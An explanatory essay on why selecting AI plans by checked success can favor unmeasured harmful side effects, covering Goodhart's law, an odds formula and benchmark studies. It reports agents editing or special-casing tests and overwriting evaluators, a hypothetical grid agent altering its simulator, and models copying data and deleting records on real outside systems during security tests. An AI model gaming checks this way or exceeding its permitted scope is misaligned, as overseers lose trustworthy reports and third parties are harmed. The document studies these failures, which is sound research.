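# Why optimizing for checked success can select plans with unmeasured side effects

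## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Developers often choose among an AI system's possible ways of doing a task by checking which of them work. They might run a test suite or have a reviewer look at the result, then put the successful attempts into use or train the system further on them. One argument in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is that this kind of selection can favor plans that succeed by doing damage nobody measures, and that searching harder makes the problem worse. The argument isn't specific to machines, and its older parts come from economics and management science. It has several steps, which hold under different conditions.

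### A power grid and its software

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The utility company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts itself down for protection. So the agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of shutdowns and therefore outages. It also edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The agent now scores well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has increased.

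Loosening the thresholds and editing the simulator together make up a *plan*, a course of action that the agent could choose for the task. A *policy*, here the agent's trained behavior, is a rule that produces plans. The simulation tests are a *success check*, which can be any test, program or reviewer that decides whether a plan achieved the requested result. The extra blackout risk is a *side effect*, a change that the plan causes but that wasn't part of the request. Many side effects are harmless, such as a change in a log file's layout, but this one might be catastrophic. It goes unnoticed because the grid's real safety margin has become an *unmeasured quantity*, something people care about that no check records.

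The outage count and the test results are the *proxy*, the score that the agent optimizes. The *true value* is what the utility and its customers want, roughly a supply that stays on without wrecked transformers or regional blackouts. The proxy tracks the true value only in part, though it may do so rather well in ordinary times, since a well-kept grid has fewer outages than a neglected one. That would be a sensible reason for the utility to have picked this proxy.

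The *base distribution* is the mix of plans that would come out before any selection for success. This unselected mix can be safe. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent taking random actions on the grid might cause minor disruptions, but it would need real skill even to get a code change accepted, let alone to do great harm. They attribute catastrophe to competence, and they prove, under assumptions about how preferences and outcomes relate, that virtually any fixed objective defined over outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe.

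### Four ways that selection happens

The simplest way to optimize for checked success is to discard failures. The agent drafts changes to the grid software, the utility tests them, and every draft that fails is rejected. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses this as its basic model of selection, in which a regulator sets a threshold on a metric and permits whatever meets it.

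When the utility keeps the best of *n* attempts, the agent drafts, say, sixteen changes and the utility adopts the one with the fewest predicted outages. With a graded score like this, each extra draft tends to raise the score needed to win, whereas with a pass-or-fail test, extra drafts produce more passing drafts without changing the mix among them.

Training on success changes the policy, because rewarding plans that pass the check makes the model more likely to produce similar plans. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a form of selection in which the survivors of one generation supply the next. Training is similar in that each round starts from the policy that earlier rounds produced. A habit acquired this way can later appear on tasks where no check runs.

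The model also searches while it plans. The agent considers several edits, predicts what each would do to the outage count, and drops the weak ones before it writes any code. An outside observer may see only the chosen edit and have little idea how many others the agent rejected. A procedure that improves a single plan in small steps toward a higher score is also, in effect, selecting from all the plans it could have reached. The formal model of Marklund and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which an agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, given what it knows of its environment.

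In practice these combine. For example, a company can train a model on success, let it plan, sample ten plans from it and throw out those that fail.

### Measuring how strong the selection is

*Selection strength* is how far selection moves the mix of plans from the base distribution. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed measuring it in bits. He took the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved, then calculated the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, so the fraction becomes the chance of doing at least as well without optimizing. By this measure, keeping the best fraction *q* of the base distribution of plans amounts to log₂(1/*q*) bits of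 selection.

Suppose the grid agent is equally likely to propose any of eight changes, and the utility ranks them by predicted outages. Keeping the best two makes *q* 1/4, which is 2 bits of selection. Keeping only the best one is 3 bits. Each halving of *q* adds a bit, so selecting a one-in-a-thousand plan takes about 10 bits and a one-in-a-million plan about 20. If a quarter of all drafts pass a pass-or-fail test, discarding the failures is 2 bits of selection whether the agent wrote eight drafts or eight thousand.

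The number of bits depends on the choice of base distribution. The same change to the grid code may be a one-in-a-billion event among random edits but quite ordinary for a trained agent. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem. The count also uses only the ranking, so 3 bits might correspond to a large improvement or a trivial one. When the ranking comes from a proxy, the bits measure progress on the proxy, which doesn't guarantee any progress on the true value.

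### Goodhart's law, the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's Curse

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it as a means of control. He was talking about central banks, which had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with incomes. Goodhart recalled, in a piece reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the relationships then broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. His throwaway line became known as Goodhart's law. A second idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the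 estimates have no bias. Yudkowsky later combined the two as *Goodhart's Curse*, the idea that a powerful search for high proxy scores will tend to find the places where the proxy exceeds the true value.

The optimizer's curse is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler's illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are each worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 even though each estimate was unbiased. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, to about 2.0 for 30 options and about 3.2 for 1,000.

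Choosing any option in that example does no harm, because every option was worth zero. Harm becomes likely when the bad options also have the large errors. Suppose the utility compares eight software changes by estimating how many outages each would prevent in a year. Four are routine changes that would each prevent 10 outages, and their estimates have a standard error of 2. The other four are unfamiliar changes that would each add 10 outages, and their estimates have a standard error of 40. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the eight estimates belongs to a harmful change about three times in four. A random draw would pick a harmful change half the time, so choosing the highest estimate makes a bad result more likely, even though all the estimates are unbiased.

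Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism." The analyst starts from a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth and moves each estimate toward it, adjusting uncertain estimates more. A utility that knew the standard errors in the example would put very little weight on a spectacular forecast for an unfamiliar change. But the method requires knowing those errors and having a sound prior, and a wide enough search will also turn up options for which the prior or the error estimates are badly wrong.

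Goodhart's Curse adds an error that better estimates cannot fix, because the fault is in what the score counts. More data would give the utility a more accurate forecast of outages, but loosening the thresholds would still get the best score. The grid agent does not have to want a blackout to choose that plan. The search selects plans with high scores, and high scores are easy to reach where the score is wrong. Changing a threshold takes minutes, while replacing worn equipment across a whole grid takes years.

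An imperfect proxy does not always lead to harm. If the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the option with the top score has the highest expected true value and is usually a good choice, though less good than its score suggests. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also notes this gap. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal can diverge.

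### The premises and three conclusions

Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. For most tasks, many different plans would pass the success check.
2. These plans differ in their side effects, and the check fails to record some of the harmful ones.
3. Developers, the training process or the model's own planning select among plans by the result of the check.
4. Harmful shortcuts often make success easier, so harmful plans pass more often, or score higher, than harmless ones.
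5. Measured and unmeasured quantities compete, so beyond some point a plan can gain score only by giving up something that no check records.
6. Developers screen out plans whose harms they notice, and they notice some harms more readily than others.

People draw three conclusions from premises like these and often run them together:

- **A.** Harmful plans form a larger share of the plans that pass than of the base distribution, and stronger selection raises the share further.
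- **B.** Selection pushes unmeasured quantities to extremes.
- **C.** The harmful side effects that survive screening are the ones that are hardest to detect.

A, B and C all depend on premises 1 to 3. A also depends on premise 4, B on premise 5 and C on premise 6, so a reader can accept one of the three and reject the others.

Conclusion A is about proportions, so it is false wherever harmful plans pass no more often than harmless ones. For example, an agent that deletes half of the grid's codebase will usually fail its tests, so the check works as a safety filter for that kind of harm. It doesn't filter out the altered thresholds, at least once the agent has edited the simulator that might have caught them. A can also be true without mattering much, for instance if the share of harmful plans doubles from one in a million to two in a million.

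Conclusion B is about amounts, so it can hold even if the share of harmful plans never changes. For example, every plan for cutting outages might reduce the grid's safety margin a little, and strong selection might favor the plans that use it up. B fails if the unmeasured quantity does not trade off against the score, or if something outside the search, such as a physical limit, keeps it in bounds. It also fails for arbitrarily chosen quantities. There is no reason to expect selection for fewer outages to make variable names in the code longer rather than shorter. A safety margin is different because engineers have deliberately set it high, so most disturbances will lower it.

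The direction of the proxy's error matters too. *The reverse Goodhart problem* gives the example of someone who cares about total welfare but maximizes the welfare of the worst off. Optimizing hard for this cautious proxy yields more true value than the proxy indicates, and the post infers that anyone who predicts a Goodhart failure is relying on particular knowledge about the proxy and the value behind it. One reader objected that the cautious proxy already has the true value built into it. That is a fair objection to using the example as a recipe, but the example still counts against the idea that every proxy errs in the harmful direction. The formal results also need to be read cautiously. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward makes it *possible* for the expected proxy score to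 rise while the expected true value falls. This leaves open how often a search would produce that outcome.

Conclusion C is about how visible the remaining harms are, and it could be true even if A and B were both false. Screening might remove nine-tenths of the harmful plans and leave a remainder in which nearly every harm is well hidden. For example, a reviewer who compares the grid's threshold settings before and after a change will catch a plan that suppresses shutdowns by altering those settings. A change to how the software averages its sensor readings could suppress just as many shutdowns and look like routine maintenance. C is false if reviewers miss all kinds of harm at about the same rate, or if developers respond to a harm they catch by removing its cause, which also eliminates better-hidden harms with the same cause.

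## What success checks for AI agents leave unmeasured

Researchers can directly test premise 2, that success checks fail to record some harmful side effects. They can add an unwanted change to a working plan and see whether the plan still passes the check. They can also examine work that has already passed for defects that the check did not cover. Studies of both kinds appeared in 2025 and 2026, nearly all of them about AI agents that write or operate software.

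### Postconditions and frame conditions

A full specification of a task has two parts. The *postcondition* is what must be true when the task is done, and the *frame condition* is what the work must leave unchanged. If a manager asks an assistant to move a meeting to three o'clock, the postcondition is that the meeting now starts at three. The frame condition is that the other meetings stay where they were, the calendar holds only one copy of this meeting, and nobody outside the team gets an invitation. In the power grid example, the lower outage count is part of the postcondition, while the safety thresholds are part of the frame condition. The difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged is known as the frame problem, after a 1969 paper by the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes.

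People who write checks naturally start with the postcondition, meaning what should be true after the task, because the request supplies most of it. For a meeting, for example, they look up its start time. Checking the frame condition, meaning that nothing else should change, requires comparing everything else before and after, and some of it changes for good reasons, such as timestamps and record numbers. Many tasks also have more than one correct end state. A check that wrongly rejects a good solution annoys whoever submitted it, but nobody has much reason to investigate a check that wrongly passes a bad one.

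### An audit of two agent benchmarks

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests how well the checks in two benchmarks cover each condition. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI agents. In AppWorld, agents use simulated everyday apps for things like payments and music. In WorkArena, they fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business platform. Both benchmarks use a program called a verifier to decide whether an agent succeeded, and some developers also use its result as the reward in training.

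The method comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich started from each benchmark's reference solution, which does the task correctly, and changed one thing by hand. Some edits left the requested work missing or wrong, for example by skipping the last step, entering a different amount, or claiming success without doing anything. Other edits kept all the requested work and added something. In AppWorld, the edited run repeated its last write (an action that changes stored data). In WorkArena, it filled in a form field not mentioned in the task.

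Some edits do no harm, so passing an edited run is not necessarily a verifier error. For example, liking a song twice may leave a single like. Abrich therefore counted a pass as a false positive only when an inspection of the stored data, independent of the verifier, confirmed the unwanted effect. In AppWorld, Abrich counted the rows that each run had added, changed or removed in every database table and compared the counts with those of the correct run. In WorkArena, Abrich read the saved record back and compared both the requested fields and the extra one.

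| Benchmark | Planted error | Runs graded | Rejected | Passed, no confirmed error | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Missing or wrong work | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| AppWorld | Repeated last write | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| WorkArena | Missing or wrong work | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Extra field filled in | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The verifiers were very good at catching missing or wrong work. The nine WorkArena runs that passed had each left out a field whose default value was already correct. The AppWorld figure of 6 in 48 understates the problem with repeated writes, because in 33 runs the repeat made no change that the counters could detect. The tests accepted 6 of the 15 repeats that made an additional change.

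Three of the six duplicates come from a task about the bill for a work dinner. The agent has to send a payment request to each coworker who has not paid their share, which takes three requests in the version that Abrich describes. The edited run sent the last request again, so one coworker received two requests and an extra notification. The tests cover part of the frame condition by checking that the run changed only the expected tables and did not edit or delete any existing requests. But they match new requests to expected shares by receiver without counting the requests, so two identical requests to the same person are treated as one entry.

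Abrich closed this gap by adding one assertion, which fails the run unless there is exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money. The other three duplicates came from a task in which the edited run added the same song to a queue twice, and a similar assertion about the queue's length caught those. The amended tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. The fix is narrow, though. Abrich also tried the amended tests on 13 older agent runs that had passed the original tests, and the amended tests still passed one in which the agent had started playing music while adding songs to the queue.

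WorkArena's gap has a different cause. Its designers did write a frame check, a script on the form page that sets a flag when any field outside the task changes. But the script stores the flag in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page, so the flag is usually gone by the time the verifier reads it. All 36 runs in the table passed under a single check after submission. Abrich then called the verifier after every field entry, and it caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first. Among the runs that filled it last, the verifier caught all 4 where the field was a drop-down menu but gave full reward to all 8 where it was a text field or a link to another record. A repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

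These counts are weak evidence of how common such gaps are, and the paper doesn't estimate their prevalence. Abrich wrote every edit by hand after reading the verifiers' source code, so the contrast between the two kinds of error partly reflects where Abrich looked. The runs are also far from independent, since the six AppWorld duplicates come from two task templates with three variants each, and the 36 WorkArena runs cover twelve fields on two kinds of form. Another 48 scheduled WorkArena comparisons produced no usable result. Abrich also runs a company that develops tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect.

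Some evidence from unedited runs is fairly reassuring. Among 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the same request twice, so agents do make this mistake unprompted. All 29 failed their tests, nine of them on a test that required exactly one new request, and none of the 89 passing runs contained a repeat. Those runs were on other tasks, so they can't show how often an agent would send a duplicate that the faulty tests miss. Abrich also cites concurrent work by S. Sun, who altered the final data in three agent benchmarks. The official checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, a much lower miss rate, but all ten misses were again collateral changes to data outside the task.

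Three published training methods use the work-dinner task and would give the duplicate full reward. Abrich did not test whether training leads agents to exploit gaps like this.

### Working code that is insecure

Programmers check most software with unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automated checks and found that unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, whereas checks that match an answer to an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Unit tests can easily miss security flaws. Someone who asks for a login page does not want it to let strangers in, but they may not think to say so, and ordinary tests use typical inputs rather than the ones an attacker would try.

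Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 feature requests in real open-source projects. For each feature, a human programmer had once committed a vulnerable version, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the security problem. They then ran one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and another to check whether the known vulnerability had returned. The best-performing agent, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, which means 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

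In one case, the agent had to write a password-checking function for the web framework Django. Its function gave correct answers but returned faster for some accounts than for others, and an attacker could use the difference to work out which usernames exist. Testing whether the function accepts the right passwords would not reveal this.

Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a human had already got wrong once, so the 79.3% figure does not describe everyday programming. Forgetting about security does not fully explain the figure. When the researchers told the agent which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, these shares were 14.5% and 50%.

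Other benchmarks show the same pattern. In *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent tested gave correct and secure code in 23.8% of cases. The benchmark also separates code that contains a known vulnerability from code that a scanner merely flags as suspicious, which matters because scanners raise false alarms. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a repair that looked successful because the agent had added a length check and renamed some variables. The unsafe system call it was meant to remove was still there, but the available tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. The repair also failed the postcondition, since removing the vulnerability was the task. Tests can miss part of the requested result when that part has no visible effect in normal use.

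### Working code that is hard to maintain or unfit to merge

Maintainability is how easily other people or agents can change the code later. Tests of the code's current behavior do not measure it. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on tasks from 78 software projects. They deleted the bodies of some functions and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only the versions that passed all the existing tests. They then asked an agent to solve a follow-up task, starting from either the agent-written code or the original human code.

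The follow-up agent did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points. One of the four exceptions was a gain of 6.2 points, but on a set of only 16 tasks. In the 454 cases where the starting code determined whether the agent succeeded, it succeeded with the human-written version 64% of the time. Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain which version would cause problems. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code validated inputs and handled errors.

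*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how code changes when agents keep extending their own work. It used 36 problems whose requirements grow over a total of 196 stages, and it hid the tests from the agents. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became increasingly concentrated in a few overgrown functions, which the paper calls structural erosion. The code also became more repetitive or wordy in 75.5% of runs. Agent code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written projects. Instructions to write clean code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. These figures may not translate into more maintenance work, because erosion is a proxy based on the same kind of complexity measure that explained little in the experiment by Patel and colleagues.

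A more practical test is whether the people who run a project would accept the code. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents, without telling them who wrote each one. Because maintainers are sometimes harsh or inconsistent, METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. Even after adjusting for this, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge.

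Side effects explain only part of that half. Some of the changes broke other code, which violates the frame condition, and others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. But the maintainers rejected some because they didn't properly fix the problem, which means the tests didn't cover part of the postcondition. METR also notes that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally get feedback and revise.

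Merged code can still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes. At the time of merging, the changes that would later need fixing looked almost the same as the rest.

### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

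*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on the trend. It compares 32 models from seven families, covering three successive generations of each, on 119 small programming tasks. Each model wrote 100 solutions per task. The researchers ran ordinary tests on every program and also gave it an input designed to trigger the weakness that the task was about. The gap is the share of all solutions that work but are insecure. In the newest flagship models, it ranges from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every family has narrowed its gap since the first generation on at least one of two measures, single attempts or the best of fifty, but none has closed it.

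Whether Google's models improved depends on the measure. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of solutions that worked rose from 69% to 94%, while the gap for single attempts barely changed. Dividing the gap by the share of working solutions shows that about 44% of the older model's working programs were insecure, compared with about 30% of the newer model's. Conclusion A is about this second measure, the share of harmful plans among those that pass, which fell here.

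Results are less favorable on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared two generations of Gemini on the SusVibes features that all the models had built. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure 30.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro's only 21.4%, although the newer model did well in one of the three agent frameworks. Endor Labs, a software-security vendor, has extended SusVibes to newer models. In its tests from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor produced working code for 84.9% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.2%. The figures for the older Claude Sonnet 4, running in SWE-agent, were 55.3% and 7.8%. The newer system solved far more tasks, but about 87% of its working solutions were insecure, compared with about 86% for the older one.

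These scores need some care because Endor Labs found that newer agents sometimes ignored instructions and looked up the original fix in the project's history. Endor Labs had to add a module to detect this. In a later round, it ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for both working and secure code.

Newer models can also bring back old weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were worse than earlier ones at preventing inputs from using up a computer's resources. The older models wrote a plain text search, but the newer ones wrote a more flexible one that accepts patterns, and an attacker can supply a pattern that takes extremely long to process. Nearly every model of every generation failed to stop users from forging entries in a log file.

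Evidence on other kinds of quality is weaker. METR found that maintainers' approval rates were rising about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would widen the gap between them. But this result was only marginally significant, and among the leading models alone the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. Orlanski and colleagues found that structural erosion, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

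On balance, security in small programs is improving, security in large projects has lagged well behind functionality, and whether maintainability is improving depends on the developer. These trends are not a clean test of whether stronger selection makes security or maintainability worse. Newer models have usually had more training on checked success, but they also differ in size, data and safety training, any of which could affect the results.

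### Security tests that reached real systems

In the coding studies, the unmeasured harm stayed inside a test environment or would take effect only if someone merged the code. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model received a fictional scenario and a target machine and had to retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag." The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

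None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise or limited where the model could search. The written task therefore had a clear postcondition, finding the flag, but omitted the obvious frame condition of leaving other people's systems alone. In one incident, the model mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.

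In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that the internet they could reach was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, in which they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

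Anthropic found no definitive root cause for these incidents, so they don't prove that rewarding success taught the models to ignore everything else. It saw examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but these did not become more frequent as training went on. In a simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts behavior on real systems.

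Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which in effect restored some of the missing frame condition. Clues that the attack was unauthorized made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behavior this severe. They had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one.

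## How selecting for success changes the share of harmful plans

Whether harmful plans make up a larger share of the plans that pass than of the base distribution (Conclusion A) depends on how often they pass compared with clean plans. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

### The odds formula

Suppose an agent produces *N* plans for a task and a fraction *h* of them are harmful. Harmful plans pass the check with probability *a*, and clean plans pass with probability *b*. On average, *N* × *h* × *a* harmful plans pass and *N* × (1 − *h*) × *b* clean plans pass. Dividing the harmful passes by the clean passes cancels *N* and leaves:

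odds of harm among passing plans = *h*/(1 − *h*) × *a*/*b*

Here *h*/(1 − *h*) is the prior odds, the number of harmful plans for each clean one before selection. Selection multiplies these odds by the pass ratio, *a*/*b*. Odds of *o* correspond to a share of *o*/(1 + *o*), so odds of 3 to 1 are a share of 75%. The formula holds regardless of what the agent wants or how it came up with its plans.

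If harm helps a plan pass, as the altered thresholds do in the power grid example, the pass ratio is above one and the harmful share rises. Only this case supports conclusion A. If harm doesn't affect whether a plan passes, the ratio is one and the share stays the same, as with the duplicate payment request that AppWorld's tests accepted. If harm makes a plan less likely to pass, the ratio is below one and the share falls.

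Selection can raise the share of harmful plans even when the harm doesn't help them succeed, because the formula uses only the two pass rates. For example, agents with wide access to a company's systems might finish more tasks and also disturb more things. Selecting for finished tasks would then favor agents that cause more disturbances, even if the disturbances didn't help finish the tasks.

The overall share of harmful plans can also stay almost the same while the kinds of harm change. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful, half because they delete needed files and half because they edit the tests. If 5% of the file-deleting plans pass, along with 90% of the test-editing plans and 50% of the clean plans, then 0.95% of the passing plans are harmful. But test-editing plans now make up about 95% of the harmful ones, up from half before selection.

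### Why the difficulty of honest success matters

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 plans, 100 use a harmful shortcut and 9,900 are clean. The mix is the same for three tasks of different difficulty.

| Task | Clean plans that pass | Shortcut plans that pass | Harmful share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: clean plans pass 50%, shortcuts 90% | 4,950 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Hard: clean plans pass 0.1%, shortcuts 30% | 9.9 | 30 | 75% |
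| Impossible: clean plans never pass, shortcuts sometimes do | 0 | Any number above zero | 100% |

The shortcut is less reliable on the hard task than on the easy one, so fewer harmful plans pass. Their share still rises about fortyfold, because honest success is 500 times rarer. The effect depends on how hard it is to succeed honestly compared with how hard it is to cheat. The harmful share can grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by the overall pass rate, which is very large on a hard task.

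The amount of harm also depends on whether the developer keeps trying. A developer who allows a single attempt gets a harmful plan that passes 0.9% of the time on the easy task and 0.3% of the time on the hard one. A developer who draws new plans until one passes needs about two attempts on the easy task and about 250 on the hard one, where the plan that passes is harmful 75% of the time. Giving up on tasks after repeated failures, or asking a person to look at them, therefore avoids much of the problem.

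Raising the score a plan needs to pass can have the same effect as moving from the easy task to the hard one. If shortcuts reach very high scores readily and few honest plans can, each increase in the required score raises the pass ratio. But if shortcuts produce only mediocre results, a higher required score lowers the ratio, and stronger selection makes the selected plans safer. The second half of conclusion A, that stronger selection raises the harmful share further, therefore needs evidence about the particular task.

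### Experiments with tasks that have no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks that match the bottom row of the table. The researchers took 349 bug fixes in real projects from the benchmark SWE-bench and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, then changed the unit tests to contradict the written instructions. A "one-off" change altered a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. A "conflicting" change kept the original test and added another with a different expected answer. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test, so any agent that passed had cheated.

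GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second one. GPT-5 once created an object type that counted as equal to any text, which satisfied two contradictory tests.

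Every pass here counts as harmful by construction, so these percentages measure how often an agent both tries a shortcut and makes it work, which corresponds to *h* × *a* in the formula. Cheating on a test is only a stand-in for harm, and some passes may reflect confusion about which requirement was right. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that justified the wrong behavior as "backward compatibility," and they could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

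Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated *more* on the impossible versions of tasks that had been easy in the original benchmark. They suggest that a complicated codebase takes time to understand even for an agent that is only trying to cheat. Honest success was impossible on all these tasks, so the comparison isolates the effect of difficulty on cheating. Difficulty can reduce cheating too, so it raises the harmful share only when it reduces honest success proportionally more.

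Letting agents resubmit after a failed test had a modest effect. It raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop had a much larger effect on some models. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating, from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, though a similar change on the larger SWE-bench tasks only reduced it from 66% to 54%. Instructions like these change the base distribution, since the model proposes fewer shortcuts in the first place.

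Results from newer benchmarks vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% for 13 leading models on tasks that use software tools. Strengthening the graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success, which suggests that the agents mostly hadn't needed the exploits to succeed. Another benchmark asked for general logical rules but checked only the labels those rules produced. Some trained models listed the labels one by one instead, one of them on as many as 74% of the hard tasks. In a training experiment, models could overwrite their own evaluator. Their early attempts to do so failed and they backed off, but they succeeded later, most readily when reward for honest work was scarce.

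### Weak tests that training did not exploit

Imperfect checks are common. According to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. But training won't necessarily reinforce every exploit an attacker can find. If every gap led to exploitation, training on automated tests would rarely produce useful models.

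Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect on training directly. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Two copies of a small coding model trained for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python tasks, and the experiment was repeated with five random seeds. One copy earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang then scored both copies with the larger kind of test suite on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

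The arm with strengthened tests ended 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The arm with weak tests had collected 8.37 points more reward in training, but this inflated score came with no measurable loss of ability on new tasks. Both arms improved on the starting model. Training with weak tests also did not measurably increase the share of rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. That share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Close inspection found that slightly under half of these programs were wrong. The rest failed mostly because of problems with the larger test suite, which sometimes rejected correct code.

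The training method helps explain why the share stayed flat. Zhang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times, here eight, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so training favors both over programs that fail but can't favor the wrong one over the right one. For training to favor only wrong programs, every passing attempt in a group must be wrong. In the three model families Zhang tested, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups that contained a pass.

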